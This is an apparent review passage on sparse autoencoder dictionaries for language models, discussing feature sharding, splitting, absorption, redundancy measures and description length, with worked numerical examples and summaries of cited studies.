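Zhang and Wang use the term feature sharding for features that have nearly the same decoder direction but dissimilar encoders, and that fire in different contexts. They imagine a dictionary that divides the concept of colour among several features. One might fire only in gendered language and another only in a certain grammatical role. Whenever colour is relevant, only one of these features fires, so L0 stays low. But a researcher who traces the model's predictions back to features finds a different one in each context, and may not notice that they all represent colour.

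The main example comes from a TopK dictionary of 65,536 features trained on the small language model Pythia-160M. Feature 41902 fires on "the", while feature 46571 fires on possessives such as "whose" and "'s". The cosine similarity is 0.74 between their decoder vectors and 0.21 between their encoder vectors. On 192 passages of up to 128 tokens, feature 41902 fired 316 times and feature 46571 fired 57 times. They fired together seven times, so their Jaccard overlap is 7/(316 + 57 − 7), or 0.019.

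Such a low overlap is normal for two rare features. If all the passages were full length, two unrelated features with these firing counts would share 0.7 firings on average, so this pair fires together more often than expected by chance. The pair is unusual because its decoder directions are similar.

To compare the two features' effects, Zhang and Wang wrote 20 incomplete sentences that call for a noun such as "aim", including "Her stated" and "Every project needs a clear". They excluded two on which one of the features was already active. On the other 18, they added each feature's decoder direction, scaled to the same length, to the model's activations. The score for "aim" rose by an average of 0.56 for feature 41902 and 0.61 for feature 46571. Two control features with unrelated directions raised it by about 0.11 on average. Treated as vectors, the two features' sets of 18 changes had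 a cosine similarity of 0.94.

That figure covers the score of one token, not the effect on the whole vocabulary. Zhang and Wang chose "aim" after an exploratory search, so other tokens might show less agreement. Some similarity is expected anyway, since adding similar vectors to the same activations tends to have similar results. Still, the experiment shows that the two directions can push the model towards the same word, much more strongly than the controls do.

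Whether the two features stand for one concept or two depends partly on how finely the concepts are divided. "The" and "whose" are both determiners, words that introduce a noun phrase, so the features are redundant if the list of concepts has a single entry for determiners. If it has separate entries for definite articles and possessives, each feature has its own concept.

The two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, which is an angle of about 42°, so about 55% of each direction's squared length lies along the other. The remaining 45% may be noise, or it may distinguish "the" from "whose", so the directions alone don't show whether the two features stand for one concept.

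Another of Zhang and Wang's pairs more clearly represents two concepts. In a different dictionary for Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "they" and another on "he" and "she". Their decoder cosine is 0.76, and the two features never fired together on new test text. Both detect pronouns, but English uses different verb forms after them, as in "they are" and "she is", so the distinction helps to predict the next word. Merging the features would discard this useful information, even though their cosine is slightly higher than that of the determiner pair.

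The determiner features are therefore best treated as two related concepts with overlapping effects, unless further tests show that they are interchangeable. One test would be to replace the first feature's decoder direction with the second's wherever the first fires. If the model's predictions barely changed across the whole vocabulary, that would be a good reason to count the two as one concept.

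Zhang and Wang also searched for pairs of features that had similar decoders but clearly different encoders and fired separately. Only 2.6–3.8% of the pairs with similar decoders met all the conditions, depending on the dictionary's L0. They then had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol read contexts from the similar-decoder pairs that fired separately, whatever their encoders. In two independent readings, it described 15.8% of these pairs as distinct subclasses of a broader concept, compared with 3.3% of pairs with dissimilar decoders. For 51.4% of the pairs, at least one reading found too little evidence to judge, so the true share is uncertain.

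### Description length

The cost of describing an activation vector offers another way to decide whether an extra feature is worthwhile. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending activation vectors to someone who already has the decoder. For each active feature, the sender must identify the feature, which takes log₂ D bits in a dictionary of width D, and give its activation to a precision of B bits. This gives an approximate upper limit on the number of bits per token:

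description length ≲ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

For a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 features, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits of precision, the limit is 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 original activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits, although the comparison slightly favours the SAE because its reconstruction is imperfect. A dictionary could instead have one feature for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. L0 would then be 1, but identifying the feature would take about 1,999 bits, for a total of 2,006, so the sparsest dictionary doesn't give the shortest description. Ayonrinde and colleagues give the total as 13,993, apparently because they multiplied the two terms in the formula's brackets instead of adding them.

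The formula also shows that some kinds of redundancy lengthen the description more than others. Suppose every feature in the GPT-2 dictionary gains a copy, doubling the width to 50,000. If both copies always fire together, L0 doubles to 130 and the description takes 2,939 bits. If only one copy fires at a time, as in sharding, L0 stays at 65 and the description takes 1,470 bits, which is one more bit per active feature than without the copies.

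The extra bit identifies which copy fired. It is wasted if the choice between the copies is arbitrary, but not if it distinguishes "they" from "she". An ordinary SAE loss doesn't penalize this bit.

Ayonrinde and colleagues use a small example to show when a further feature is worth its cost. Two concepts, A and B, are each either present or absent. One dictionary has a feature for each concept. Another has three features, for A alone, B alone and both together. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well. A feature that is on with probability p takes an average of H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits to describe. If A and B are each present on 10% of inputs, the costs are:

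| Inputs with both A and B | L0 with two features | L0 with three features | Bits with two features | Bits with three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The third feature lowers L0 in both rows, so a sparsity penalty would always favour it. But it shortens the description only in the second row, where A and B usually occur together.

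Decoder cosine can't distinguish the two rows. If A and B have perpendicular directions of equal length, the direction for "both" has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them, just above Zhang and Wang's threshold. The third feature would count as redundant in both rows, even though it shortens the description by more than a quarter in the second row.

Description length has its own limits as a test of redundancy. It applies to a whole dictionary and doesn't identify which features repeat each other. It also doesn't depend on how the model uses the features, so the shortest description may not match the model's own concepts. Ayonrinde and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits is encouraging but small. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, the one with the shortest description had features resembling pen strokes that many digits could share, while sparser ones had features resembling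 whole digits from the training data.

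## Whether more specific features repeat concepts less

Specificity and redundancy both come out of the same training process, so a link between them is plausible. A simple argument suggests that a dictionary of specific features should contain few repeats:

1. A specific feature fires on little besides its concept.
2. The sparsity penalty adds a cost for each active feature, so two features that fire for one concept cost more than one.
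3. Training therefore removes the repeat and uses the spare feature for another concept.
4. Dictionaries with more specific features should therefore represent fewer concepts twice.

The penalty in this argument doesn't depend on specificity, because it is the same for two mixed features that always fire together. Specificity matters only if it makes repeats more likely to fire together, which requires the features to be sensitive too. Two features that fire on all Korean text and nothing else must fire together on every Korean token, but if each fires on only half of that text, they may never fire together. In general, perfectly specific features for one concept need never fire together if their sensitivities add up to no more than 100%.

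### When a repeat costs more

Suppose a concept is present on 4% of inputs, always at strength 1. The table compares three ways to represent it with perfectly specific features that share one decoder direction:

| Arrangement | Sensitivity of each feature | Average number of active features | Average sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 100% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Four features that always fire together, each at strength 1/4 | 100% | 0.16 | 0.04 |
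| Four features that each fire in a quarter of the contexts | 25% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A single feature, four features that fire together, and four features that divide the concept by context all reconstruct the concept equally well. TopK discourages only the four that fire together, and an L1 penalty discourages neither set of four. The features that divide the concept by context are perfectly specific and are penalized no more than a single feature on any input, yet all four represent the same concept. Feature sharding, as Zhang and Wang describe it, follows this pattern.

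Limited width can discourage repetition, because three extra features for one concept leave three fewer for the others, and every concept without a feature adds to the reconstruction error. How much it adds depends on how often the concept occurs. Suppose the direction of the common concept shifts slightly with context, so a single feature leaves a squared error of 0.01 whenever the concept is present. Four features, one per context, could remove this error and lower the average by 0.04 × 0.01, or 0.0004. Their decoder directions would still have a cosine of about 0.99 with one another.

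The three extra features could instead represent three new concepts of strength 1 that the dictionary would otherwise miss. Each would lower the average error by its concept's frequency, so the new concepts would be a better use of the features only if they occurred on more than about one input in 7,500. The sparsity penalty further favours repeats, because features for new concepts add to the number active, while features that divide an existing concept don't. Limited width therefore discourages repeats only while fairly common concepts are still missing from the dictionary.

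### The most dominant features

Zhang and Wang provide the largest relevant body of evidence, having evaluated more than 600 SAEs and sampled over 28,000 features. They ranked each dictionary's features by average dominance and compared the top quarter with the rest. On DAME, which tests whether an explanation predicts the order of three activations, the top quarter averaged 61.8% and the rest 64.1%. The top quarter scored lower in 65% of the SAEs. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, at 0.28 standard deviations.

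To measure redundancy, they linked every pair of features with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, leaving out features that never fired in the sample. Features in the dominant quarter had more links than average in 71.5% of SAEs, and 1.64 times the average in the median SAE. If the dominant quarter contains a quarter of the active features, its members have about twice as many links as the other active features in the median SAE.

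Even so, links are rare. Zhang and Wang count 0.2–3.8% of the features in the dominant quarter as part of a redundant pair, depending on the architecture. The proportion is much higher among the ten most dominant features, 21–40% of which have a link to another feature in the dominant quarter.

Both results vary across the seven SAE designs. Among these, BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a batch of inputs instead of on each input. Matryoshka trains dictionaries nested inside one another. PAnneal gradually changes the form of its sparsity penalty during training. Gated computes whether a feature fires separately from how strongly it fires.

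| Architecture | DAME score of the dominant quarter | Difference from the rest, in points | Median L0 as a share of the layer's dimensions | Share of redundant pairs in the dominant quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | −5.9 | 5% | 66% |
| TopK | 59.2% | −5.1 | 7% | 77% |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | −4.0 | 5% | 84% |
| PAnneal | 67.1% | −3.2 | 21% | 86% |
| Standard ReLU | 60.5% | −1.1 | 33% | 64% |
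| JumpReLU | 58.7% | +1.1 | 53% | 52% |
| Gated | 60.8% | +1.7 | 127% | 59% |

The last column covers only pairs whose two features belong to the same quarter, so an even spread would give about 25%. It also excludes pairs in the least dominant quarter that involve dead features. With those pairs included, JumpReLU has more redundant pairs in the least dominant quarter (34%) than in the most dominant one (30%).

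JumpReLU and Gated SAEs are the exceptions on DAME, with no significant difference for either. Zhang and Wang suggest that the high L0 of these SAEs is responsible. The median Gated SAE activates more features on each input than the layer has dimensions, so no feature supplies much of the total. On artificial data, where they controlled sparsity directly, dominant features did significantly worse in all 15 JumpReLU dictionaries but in only three of the 15 Gated ones. High L0 may therefore explain the JumpReLU exception, but it doesn't fully explain the Gated one.

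The result also depends on the base model. In dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, the dominant quarter scored 2.7 points higher than the rest, but in one set of dictionaries for Pythia-160M it scored 6.3 points lower.

### How far the DAME gap reflects specificity

Dominant features tend to fire often, which could affect their scores. When Zhang and Wang paired each dominant feature with a less dominant one that fired about equally often, the dominant features still scored about two points lower. The paired features could still differ in content, though. Dominant features might score lower because they respond to things like grammar or position, which may be harder to describe.

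The size of the gap depends heavily on which language models write and judge the explanations. It ranged from 3 to 19 points across four combinations of two models, tested on six SAEs.

Zhang and Wang also tested two SAEs in which the dominant quarter of features had scored 11.8 and 9.5 points lower than the rest on DAME. This second test measured only whether a marked token activates the feature, and the dominant features scored 0.1 and 0.4 points higher than the rest. Specificity concerns whether a feature fires without its concept, so it is closer to this yes-or-no test than to DAME's ranking by activation strength. The DAME gap may therefore mean that the strength of dominant features is harder to predict, not that they have more meanings, though two SAEs are too few to settle the question.

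Artificial data allow a more direct measurement. Zhang and Wang trained 210 SAEs, with between 128 and 1,024 features each, on activations built from 128 known concepts. They matched each feature to its best concept on one half of the data and scored it on the other half:

corrected specificity = (s − p) / (1 − p)

Here s is the feature's specificity, and p is the share of all examples that contain the concept. A feature that fires independently of the concept scores 0 on average, and one that fires only when the concept is present scores 1. The score doesn't penalize a feature for covering only part of its concept, so low sensitivity doesn't count as a second meaning.

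At all six widths, dominant features scored 0.08–0.09 on average and the rest scored 0.10–0.11. For a concept present in 10% of examples, these scores correspond to a specificity of roughly 18% for the dominant features and 20% for the others. The difference is very consistent across SAEs but tiny, and the average feature in either group is far from specific. The score counts even the weakest activation as a firing, which probably lowers it for both groups.

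These SAEs also show low specificity with almost no measured redundancy. Across 105 of them, with 256, 512 or 1,024 features each, only 81 of 18.6 million pairs of active features had a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more. Each dictionary had at least twice as many features as there were concepts, which left ample room for repeats. Their features seem to have combined concepts instead. The dominant features in particular matched the best "A or B" combination of concepts more closely (correlation 0.62) than the best single concept (0.45).

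Decoder cosine may miss some repetition here. Suppose A, B and C have perpendicular directions of equal length. A feature that writes A and B equally then has a cosine of 0.5 with one that writes A and C equally, so the pair falls below the threshold even though both features partly represent A.

### A difference between groups

The dominance results compare groups of features, and they don't test whether specificity lowers redundancy. The features that make the dominant quarter less specific on average needn't be the ones that make it more redundant. The invented numbers below show how far apart the two can be:

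| Group | Specific and repeated | Specific and unique | Mixed and repeated | Mixed and unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dominant features | 20 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 100 other features | 10 | 60 | 0 | 30 |

Every repeated feature is specific, so the specific features here repeat concepts more often than the others do. The group averages suggest the opposite, because the dominant group is both less specific (60% against 70%) and more redundant (20% against 10%).

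Comparing whole architectures doesn't settle the question either. Those in the architecture table with a larger DAME gap tend to have a larger share of redundant pairs in the dominant quarter, but with only seven architectures, the rank correlation of 0.61 could easily be due to chance. The results for GPT-2 Small suggest that more specific features repeat concepts more. Dominant features scored higher than the rest, and in the ReLU dictionaries with 65,536 features, the dominant quarter contained 97% of the redundant pairs.

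Dominant features could also be more redundant for a reason unrelated to specificity. Dividing a concept among several features reduces training error in proportion to how often the concept occurs, so dividing common concepts reduces it most. Encoder directions offer some support for this explanation. Among redundant pairs, the average encoder cosine was 0.43 in the dominant quarter and 0.66 elsewhere, so dominant features with similar decoders differ more in what activates them. Zhang and Wang caution that only activation data can show whether such features fire on separate inputs.

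### Decorrelated activations

Yan and colleagues link monosemanticity to a different kind of non-repetition, low correlation between activations. They start from a linear model, Z = WX, in which each column of X is an input, each column of Z is the resulting activation vector, and each column of W is the direction of a concept. The off-diagonal entries of WᵀW are the overlaps between those directions, which Elhage and colleagues had used to measure superposition. If the directions don't overlap, WᵀW is a diagonal matrix D. If XᵀX is also the identity matrix, Yan and colleagues conclude that

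ZᵀZ = XᵀWᵀWX = D,

so different inputs produce uncorrelated activations. On this basis they use decorrelation as a proxy for monosemanticity.

The final equality holds only in special cases, such as when all the directions have the same length. If the diagonal entries of D are 1 and 4, and X is a rotation by 45°, the two activation vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6 even though the directions are perpendicular. Perpendicular directions also do not guarantee that neurons are monosemantic.

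The experiments used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO made the MLP activations of Llama-2-7B less similar across 1,000 inputs. Adding a penalty on correlated activations strengthened the effect and appeared to make the activations sparser. But the measure, one minus the cosine similarity between the activations for different inputs, indicates how differently the model represents two texts, not whether two of its units repeat each other.

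Correlation between units would be a poor guide to whether they are specific or whether they repeat concepts. If concepts A and B vary independently with equal variance, a unit that computes A + B and a unit that computes A − B are uncorrelated, but both mix the two concepts. If two specific features split a concept present on 4% of inputs, each firing on a different half of its occurrences, their correlation is about −0.02, so they look almost independent even though they represent the same concept. The work therefore gives little support to the idea that specific SAE features repeat concepts less.

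### Testing discovered concepts together

Some researchers use SAEs to find what distinguishes one set of texts from another. This provides a practical check on repetition, because a list of 20 findings is much less useful if half of them repeat the same point. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, studied what predicts clicks on headlines, star ratings in restaurant reviews and the party of speakers in the US Congress. *Position* (2025), which argues that SAEs are best suited to discovering unknown concepts, presents this as one of two main successes.

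The method trains a TopK SAE on embeddings, vectors that each represent a whole text. A regression with an L1 penalty then selects the 20 features that together best predict the outcome. GPT-4o describes each feature in words, such as "asks a question directly to the reader", and each description serves as a hypothesis. GPT-4o-mini marks which held-out texts fit each description, and a second regression predicts the outcome from all 20 sets of marks at once.

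Movva and colleagues count the hypotheses that remain significant in this joint regression, a measure they chose partly because it penalises redundancy. If two hypotheses apply to exactly the same texts, the regression can't separate their effects. If their marks have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of each effect is about 2.3 times what it would be with no correlation. An effect that would have been five standard errors from zero is then only 2.2 from zero, below the study's threshold of roughly three.

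Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset:

| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total significant, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

NLParam has a language model label the units of a network trained to predict the outcome. BERTopic groups similar texts into topics, and HypoGeniC prompts a language model for hypotheses directly. The SAE method clearly found more hypotheses that each added some information than these three methods did. When the number of hypotheses is fixed, a repeat takes the place of a different one. For example, when BERTopic was set to find five topics in a set of encyclopedia articles, it returned redundant topics about state highways and missed historical battles.

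Surviving the joint test doesn't make a hypothesis a separate concept. These three, all from the restaurant reviews, remained significant together:

- "mentions rude or aggressive behavior from restaurant staff"
- "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff"
- "complains about rude or unprofessional behavior from staff or management"

Three more of the 15 significant hypotheses for reviews concern staff or service. A person listing concepts would probably merge several of these, but with 10,000 held-out reviews, even a small difference between two descriptions can be statistically significant.

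The 15 hypotheses that weren't significant weren't necessarily repeats. A hypothesis can also lose significance because the description fits its feature badly or because the effect is too weak to detect. When Movva and colleagues drew 100 hypotheses from the speeches instead of 20, only 33 were significant, and weaker effects could explain the lower share as well as repetition could.

The results are also weak evidence about repetition in the whole dictionary. The first regression had already filtered out many repeats, since an L1 penalty tends to drop a feature that adds nothing to the ones already selected. For the speeches, it selected 20 of 4,096 features, and the other 4,076 could contain many copies without affecting the count. The study didn't compare more specific features with less specific ones either, so its results don't show that specificity kept the hypotheses distinct.

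### What a feature-by-feature test would need

No published study appears to relate specificity to redundancy feature by feature. Tian and colleagues come close, because they measured interpretability, sensitivity and the decoder cosine with the nearest neighbour for the same 2,061 features. Sensitivity had a correlation of 0.24 with interpretability and 0.06 with nearest-neighbour cosine. Given only these figures, the correlation between interpretability and nearest-neighbour cosine could be anywhere from about −0.95 to 0.98. The existing measurements are enough to calculate it, although an interpretability score is only a rough substitute for specificity.

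The correlation of 0.06 does not rule out the idea that repeated features divide a concept by context. Such features should have low sensitivity to the concept as a whole, but the test measures sensitivity only to text like the feature's own examples. A feature that fires on colour words only in gendered language would be tested only on such text, so it could score perfectly while missing most mentions of colour.

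*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that the more similar a feature is to its closest neighbour, the less its encoder and decoder directions tend to align. The paper attributes this to the encoder's role in limiting interference between similar features. The finding fits the idea that features with similar decoders often fire in different contexts, but it doesn't show whether those features are more or less specific than others.

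A proper test would fix the list of concepts before scoring any features, because broader concepts can raise both specificity and redundancy. Researchers who chose broad labels for some features and narrow labels for others could make the two scores appear to rise together.

The specificity score must also be independent of the rest of the dictionary. Filus and Pokuciński's TMS is not, because an exact copy of a feature can raise the original's TMS. That increase would make specificity and repetition appear linked even if they weren't. Specificity measured from concept labels avoids this problem, provided the sample includes weak firings. TMS does have the advantage of needing no outside encoder, and for SAEs trained on DINOv3, its correlation with the encoder-based MS exceeded 0.75 in 16 of 18 cases.

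The redundancy test should count how many other features represent the same concept, and use decoder cosine only as supporting evidence. A cosine threshold of 0.7 would make specific features look more redundant than mixed ones, because it catches two specific features that both represent concept A but misses two mixed features that share only A. The test should also record how often the repeats fire together, since sparsity penalties may affect only those that do.

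Comparisons should stay within one dictionary and match features on dominance and firing frequency, because both may affect specificity and redundancy. Starting with known repeats and matching each to a similar feature that has no repeat would be more efficient than sampling at random. If 2% of features are redundant, a random sample of 80 from one dictionary would contain only one or two.

A correlation found this way wouldn't show that specificity reduces repetition, since a third factor such as sparsity could affect both. To test for a causal effect, researchers would have to train dictionaries with the same width and L0 that differ only in how strongly training favours specific features, then count the repeated concepts in each.

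## How larger dictionaries divide concepts

Widening a dictionary can make its features more specific and also increase the number of features per concept. Both changes can come from feature splitting, in which several narrower features replace a broad one. Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for dogs and a larger one has ten narrower features, each for a different breed. The ten features match ten separate concepts if the list of concepts has an entry for every breed, but they all match the same concept if the list contains only "dog". In that case, each feature responds only to dogs but misses most of them.

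### From one base64 feature to many

Bricken and colleagues coined the term "feature splitting" after comparing dictionaries of different widths trained on the same one-layer model. In their best-known example, the 512-feature dictionary has one base64 feature, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. The 4,096-feature dictionary has three, which together cover about the same tokens, and the 16,384-feature dictionary has many more.

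Of the three features at the middle width, one fires mostly on letters in base64 strings and another mostly on single digits. The third had no obvious pattern until Bricken and colleagues noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. Base64 can encode any data, including ordinary text stored as ASCII, a standard numbering of English letters and punctuation. The third feature's strongest examples all contained stretches that decode to ASCII text, while none of the other two features' strongest examples did.

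Common words split even further. In one of the larger dictionaries, more than a hundred features respond mainly to "the", each in a different context.

A narrow feature in a larger dictionary can correspond to more than one broad feature in a smaller one. Bricken and colleagues linked features from different dictionaries when their activations were similar on the tokens where one of them fired. Starting from three features for technical writing in the smallest dictionary, they found that features both split and merged as dictionary width grew.

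### Repeats and real distinctions

The tokens that a feature promotes help to show whether a split reflects a distinction the model uses. The features for "the" in technical prose pass this test:

| Context in which "the" occurs | Width of dictionary | Examples of words promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical prose in general | 512 | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| Machine learning | 16,384 | dataset, classifier |
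| Abstract algebra and topology | 16,384 | quotient, subgroup |
| Gravitation and field theory | 16,384 | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

Merging the three narrow features would lose information about the next word. They are repeats only if the list of concepts includes nothing more specific than "the" or "'the' in technical prose". But these are a few selected cases, and they don't show that all the hundred-odd features for "the" differ as much.

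The base64 features for letters and digits are closer to being repeats. They promote largely the same tokens, except that the digit feature promotes digits much less. This is because the tokenizer would normally join two neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit is unlikely to follow a single-digit token. The difference is small, but it improves prediction even in a random string. The evidence that the ASCII feature has a separate meaning comes from the inputs that activate it.

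Splitting can also explain a broad feature that makes little sense by itself. Small dictionaries contain features that fire on every instance of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. The model could get the same effect from statistics about which token follows which, so using MLP capacity for such a feature would be unnecessary. In wider dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many "P" features that fire in different contexts and have different effects on the output. The small dictionary's single "P" feature was probably a blend of these.

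Other splits look more like repetition. Shi and colleagues describe a case in GPT-2 small where one two-valued property, the position of a name in a sentence, is spread over at least ten features. The features fire on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no recognisable theme. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these features play different roles in the model.

### Why training favours splitting

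Splitting can lower the training loss even when there are no finer concepts to find. Two features with different decoder directions that fire together add more to the loss than one feature pointing in the input's direction. Adding that single feature to a dictionary with spare capacity can therefore reduce the loss.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, extends this argument to dictionaries of unlimited width, where the loss has an optimal solution in which each input has its own feature. Inputs that lie in the same direction from the learned offset can share one feature, active at different strengths. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 features on points arranged in a cross, only four features were ever active, one for each arm. Activations in a language model point in far more directions, so splitting can continue as dictionaries grow much larger.

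Shi and colleagues recount a similar result from Makelov and colleagues, who used artificial data with known concepts. The data form two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so the only concept is which cloud a point belongs to. A dictionary of 1,000 features with randomly constructed directions has a lower loss than the best two-feature dictionary at every sparsity penalty up to a fairly high value. The loss therefore favours hundreds of features, even though two would describe how the data were made.

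In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that reproduce a layer's computation instead of its activations, on a small language model. The number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size, which they attribute to splitting rather than the discovery of new features. When they divided the model's weights into components, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 however many they allowed. The two methods count different things, but the contrast suggests that much of the growth comes from the dictionary method rather than the model.

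There is also a pressure against splitting. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when one shared feature is cheaper than separate features for the members of a family, such as apple, banana and pear. Their loss charges λ for each active feature. Suppose k members are present, and each adds its own part, of length α and perpendicular to the others, to what the family shares. Separate features cost kλ and leave no error. A single family feature costs λ and leaves a squared error of kα². The family feature is therefore cheaper when

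λ > α²k / (k − 1).

When α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 if two members are present at once and about 0.31 if five are. On synthetic data, the formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings. If only one member is ever present at a time, there is no threshold, because separate features reconstruct better than the family feature without activating more units. Concepts that never occur together, such as "the" in algebra and "the" in physics, are therefore the easiest to split.

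### When one concept occurs only with another

Every token for "short" also starts with S, so "starts with S" is the parent concept and "short" is the child, which never occurs without its parent. Training does not favour having the parent's feature fire on every word that starts with S and the child's feature fire alongside it on "short".

Suppose the parent occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 10%. The two concepts have perpendicular directions p and c of length 1, and each is present at strength 1. The expected arrangement has one feature that writes p and another that writes c. In the alternative, the child's feature also writes the parent's direction:

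- The parent's feature still has the decoder direction p, but its encoder direction is p − c. Its activation is 1 when the parent is alone and 1 − 1 = 0 when the child is present too.
- The child's feature has the decoder direction (p + c)/√2, which has length 1. Its encoder direction is √2·c, so its activation is 0 on the parent alone and √2 when both are present. It then writes √2 × (p + c)/√2 = p + c.

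Both arrangements reconstruct every input exactly, but the second has a lower cost:

| Input | Share of inputs | Active features, separate | Sum of activations, separate | Active features, alternative | Sum of activations, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither concept | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent alone | 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 10% | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.34 |

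Average L0 falls by a quarter and the L1 penalty by about 15%. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, called this arrangement feature absorption and proved that it lowers the sparsity penalty. Their proof lets the child's decoder vector grow to length √2, which would reduce the L1 penalty to 0.30. If the length is fixed at 1, the penalty still falls, but by less.

The saving grows when the child's own direction carries more of the activation. If c had strength 8 instead of 1, the activations of separate features would add up to 9 when both concepts are present, while the combined feature would have an activation of √65, or about 8.06. The combined feature would therefore save about 0.94, which is almost all of the parent's activation of 1.

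Training doesn't always find a solution with lower loss, so Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs on four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only with another, the SAE learned the absorbed arrangement for that pair and still recovered the other two. Absorption also appeared in a TopK-style SAE without an L1 penalty, because absorption leaves room for another feature within the limit on active features.

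Absorption can also be partial. When the parent concept's strength varied between inputs, a single combined feature could not reproduce every mixture of parent and child, so the parent's feature stayed weakly active as a correction. With both concepts at strength 1, the parent's feature had an activation of 0.22 instead of 1, and it switched off completely when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. A weaker form of absorption appeared when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time.

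Dorrell shows more generally that, in a dictionary that minimises an L1 loss, no feature fires only while another is active unless their decoder directions are identical. Absorption is then a kind of splitting, in which the parent's feature comes to mean "starts with S, but is not one of the words with its own feature".

Dorrell tested this condition on 3,700 features from a real SAE for GPT-2 small. None of the 14 million pairs broke it on the type of web text used for training, but some did on computer code and on French and German Wikipedia. On French text, for example, a feature for French loan words fired so widely that it was active every time a feature for "as" or "like" fired. Two features can therefore look like parent and child because of the text the dictionary is run on.

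### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in the language model Gemma-2-2B, using public SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. They had the model name the first letter of a word, because the correct answer to this task is always clear. Each prompt gave some example words with their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to name.

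In one SAE, feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S and has an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most such words but not on "short". Feature 1085, which fires on variants of "short", is active instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of feature 6510's. But feature 1085 activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction.

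To check that the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues switched off feature 1085. The model's score for the letter S, relative to other letters, dropped by more than 6, while switching off any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. They then removed only the part of feature 1085 that lies along the "starts with S" direction. Switching off what remained had no significant effect, so the model was using the small S component to identify the first letter of "short".

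They turned this case into a general test:

1. Train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the first letter from the model's activations.
2. Find the feature or group of features that tracks each letter. A further feature joins the group if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
3. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these features fires.
4. On those tokens, estimate how much switching off each active feature would lower the score for the right letter. Count a case of absorption if one feature's effect exceeds every other's by at least 1.0 and its cosine similarity with the probe's direction is above 0.025.

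The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly. The second step excludes ordinary splitting from the count. For instance, one SAE has separate features for lowercase and uppercase L. That division is easy to describe, and the two features can be used together, whereas there is no reason to expect feature 6510 to miss "short".

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on two other language models. Average rates reached about 35%, according to Shi and colleagues, and were higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. A wider dictionary has separate features for more individual words, and training for greater sparsity more strongly penalizes activating the letter feature alongside them.

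The absorption rates are rough. Chanin and colleagues consider them underestimates because the test misses partial absorption and cases where several features share the parent's direction. But they set the thresholds by inspecting examples, and Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has estimated how often the test wrongly reports absorption. First letters may also be an unusually favourable case, because every word has exactly one and thousands of words share it.

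The test stops working at about layer 18 of the model's 26, where the information about the letter has already moved to a later token. A version in the benchmark suite SAEBench works across layers. As Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) explain in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, it measures how much each feature contributes along the probe's direction instead of switching features off. Unlike the original test, it does not directly show that the model uses this contribution.

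### What absorption does to the measures

In the example with parent and child concepts, absorption changes some measures of the two features and leaves others untouched:

| Measure | Separate features | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity of the parent's feature | 100% | 100% |
| Sensitivity of the parent's feature | 100% | 67% |
| Specificity and sensitivity of the child's feature | 100% | 100% |
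| Jaccard overlap of their firings | 0.33 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity of their decoder directions | 0 | 0.71 |

The parent concept's feature still fires only on that concept, so it passes a test of specificity, and a test based on an explanation can easily miss the gap too. The loss appears only in sensitivity. Someone who used the feature as an alarm would get no warning in the cases common enough to have their own features.

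Across dictionaries, the first-letter features had high specificity and low sensitivity at low L0, and the reverse at high L0. The best balance came at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second, though it varied by letter. No SAE feature matched the linear probe. Absorption probably explains only part of the low sensitivity, since a sparser dictionary also drops weak activations unrelated to a narrower feature.

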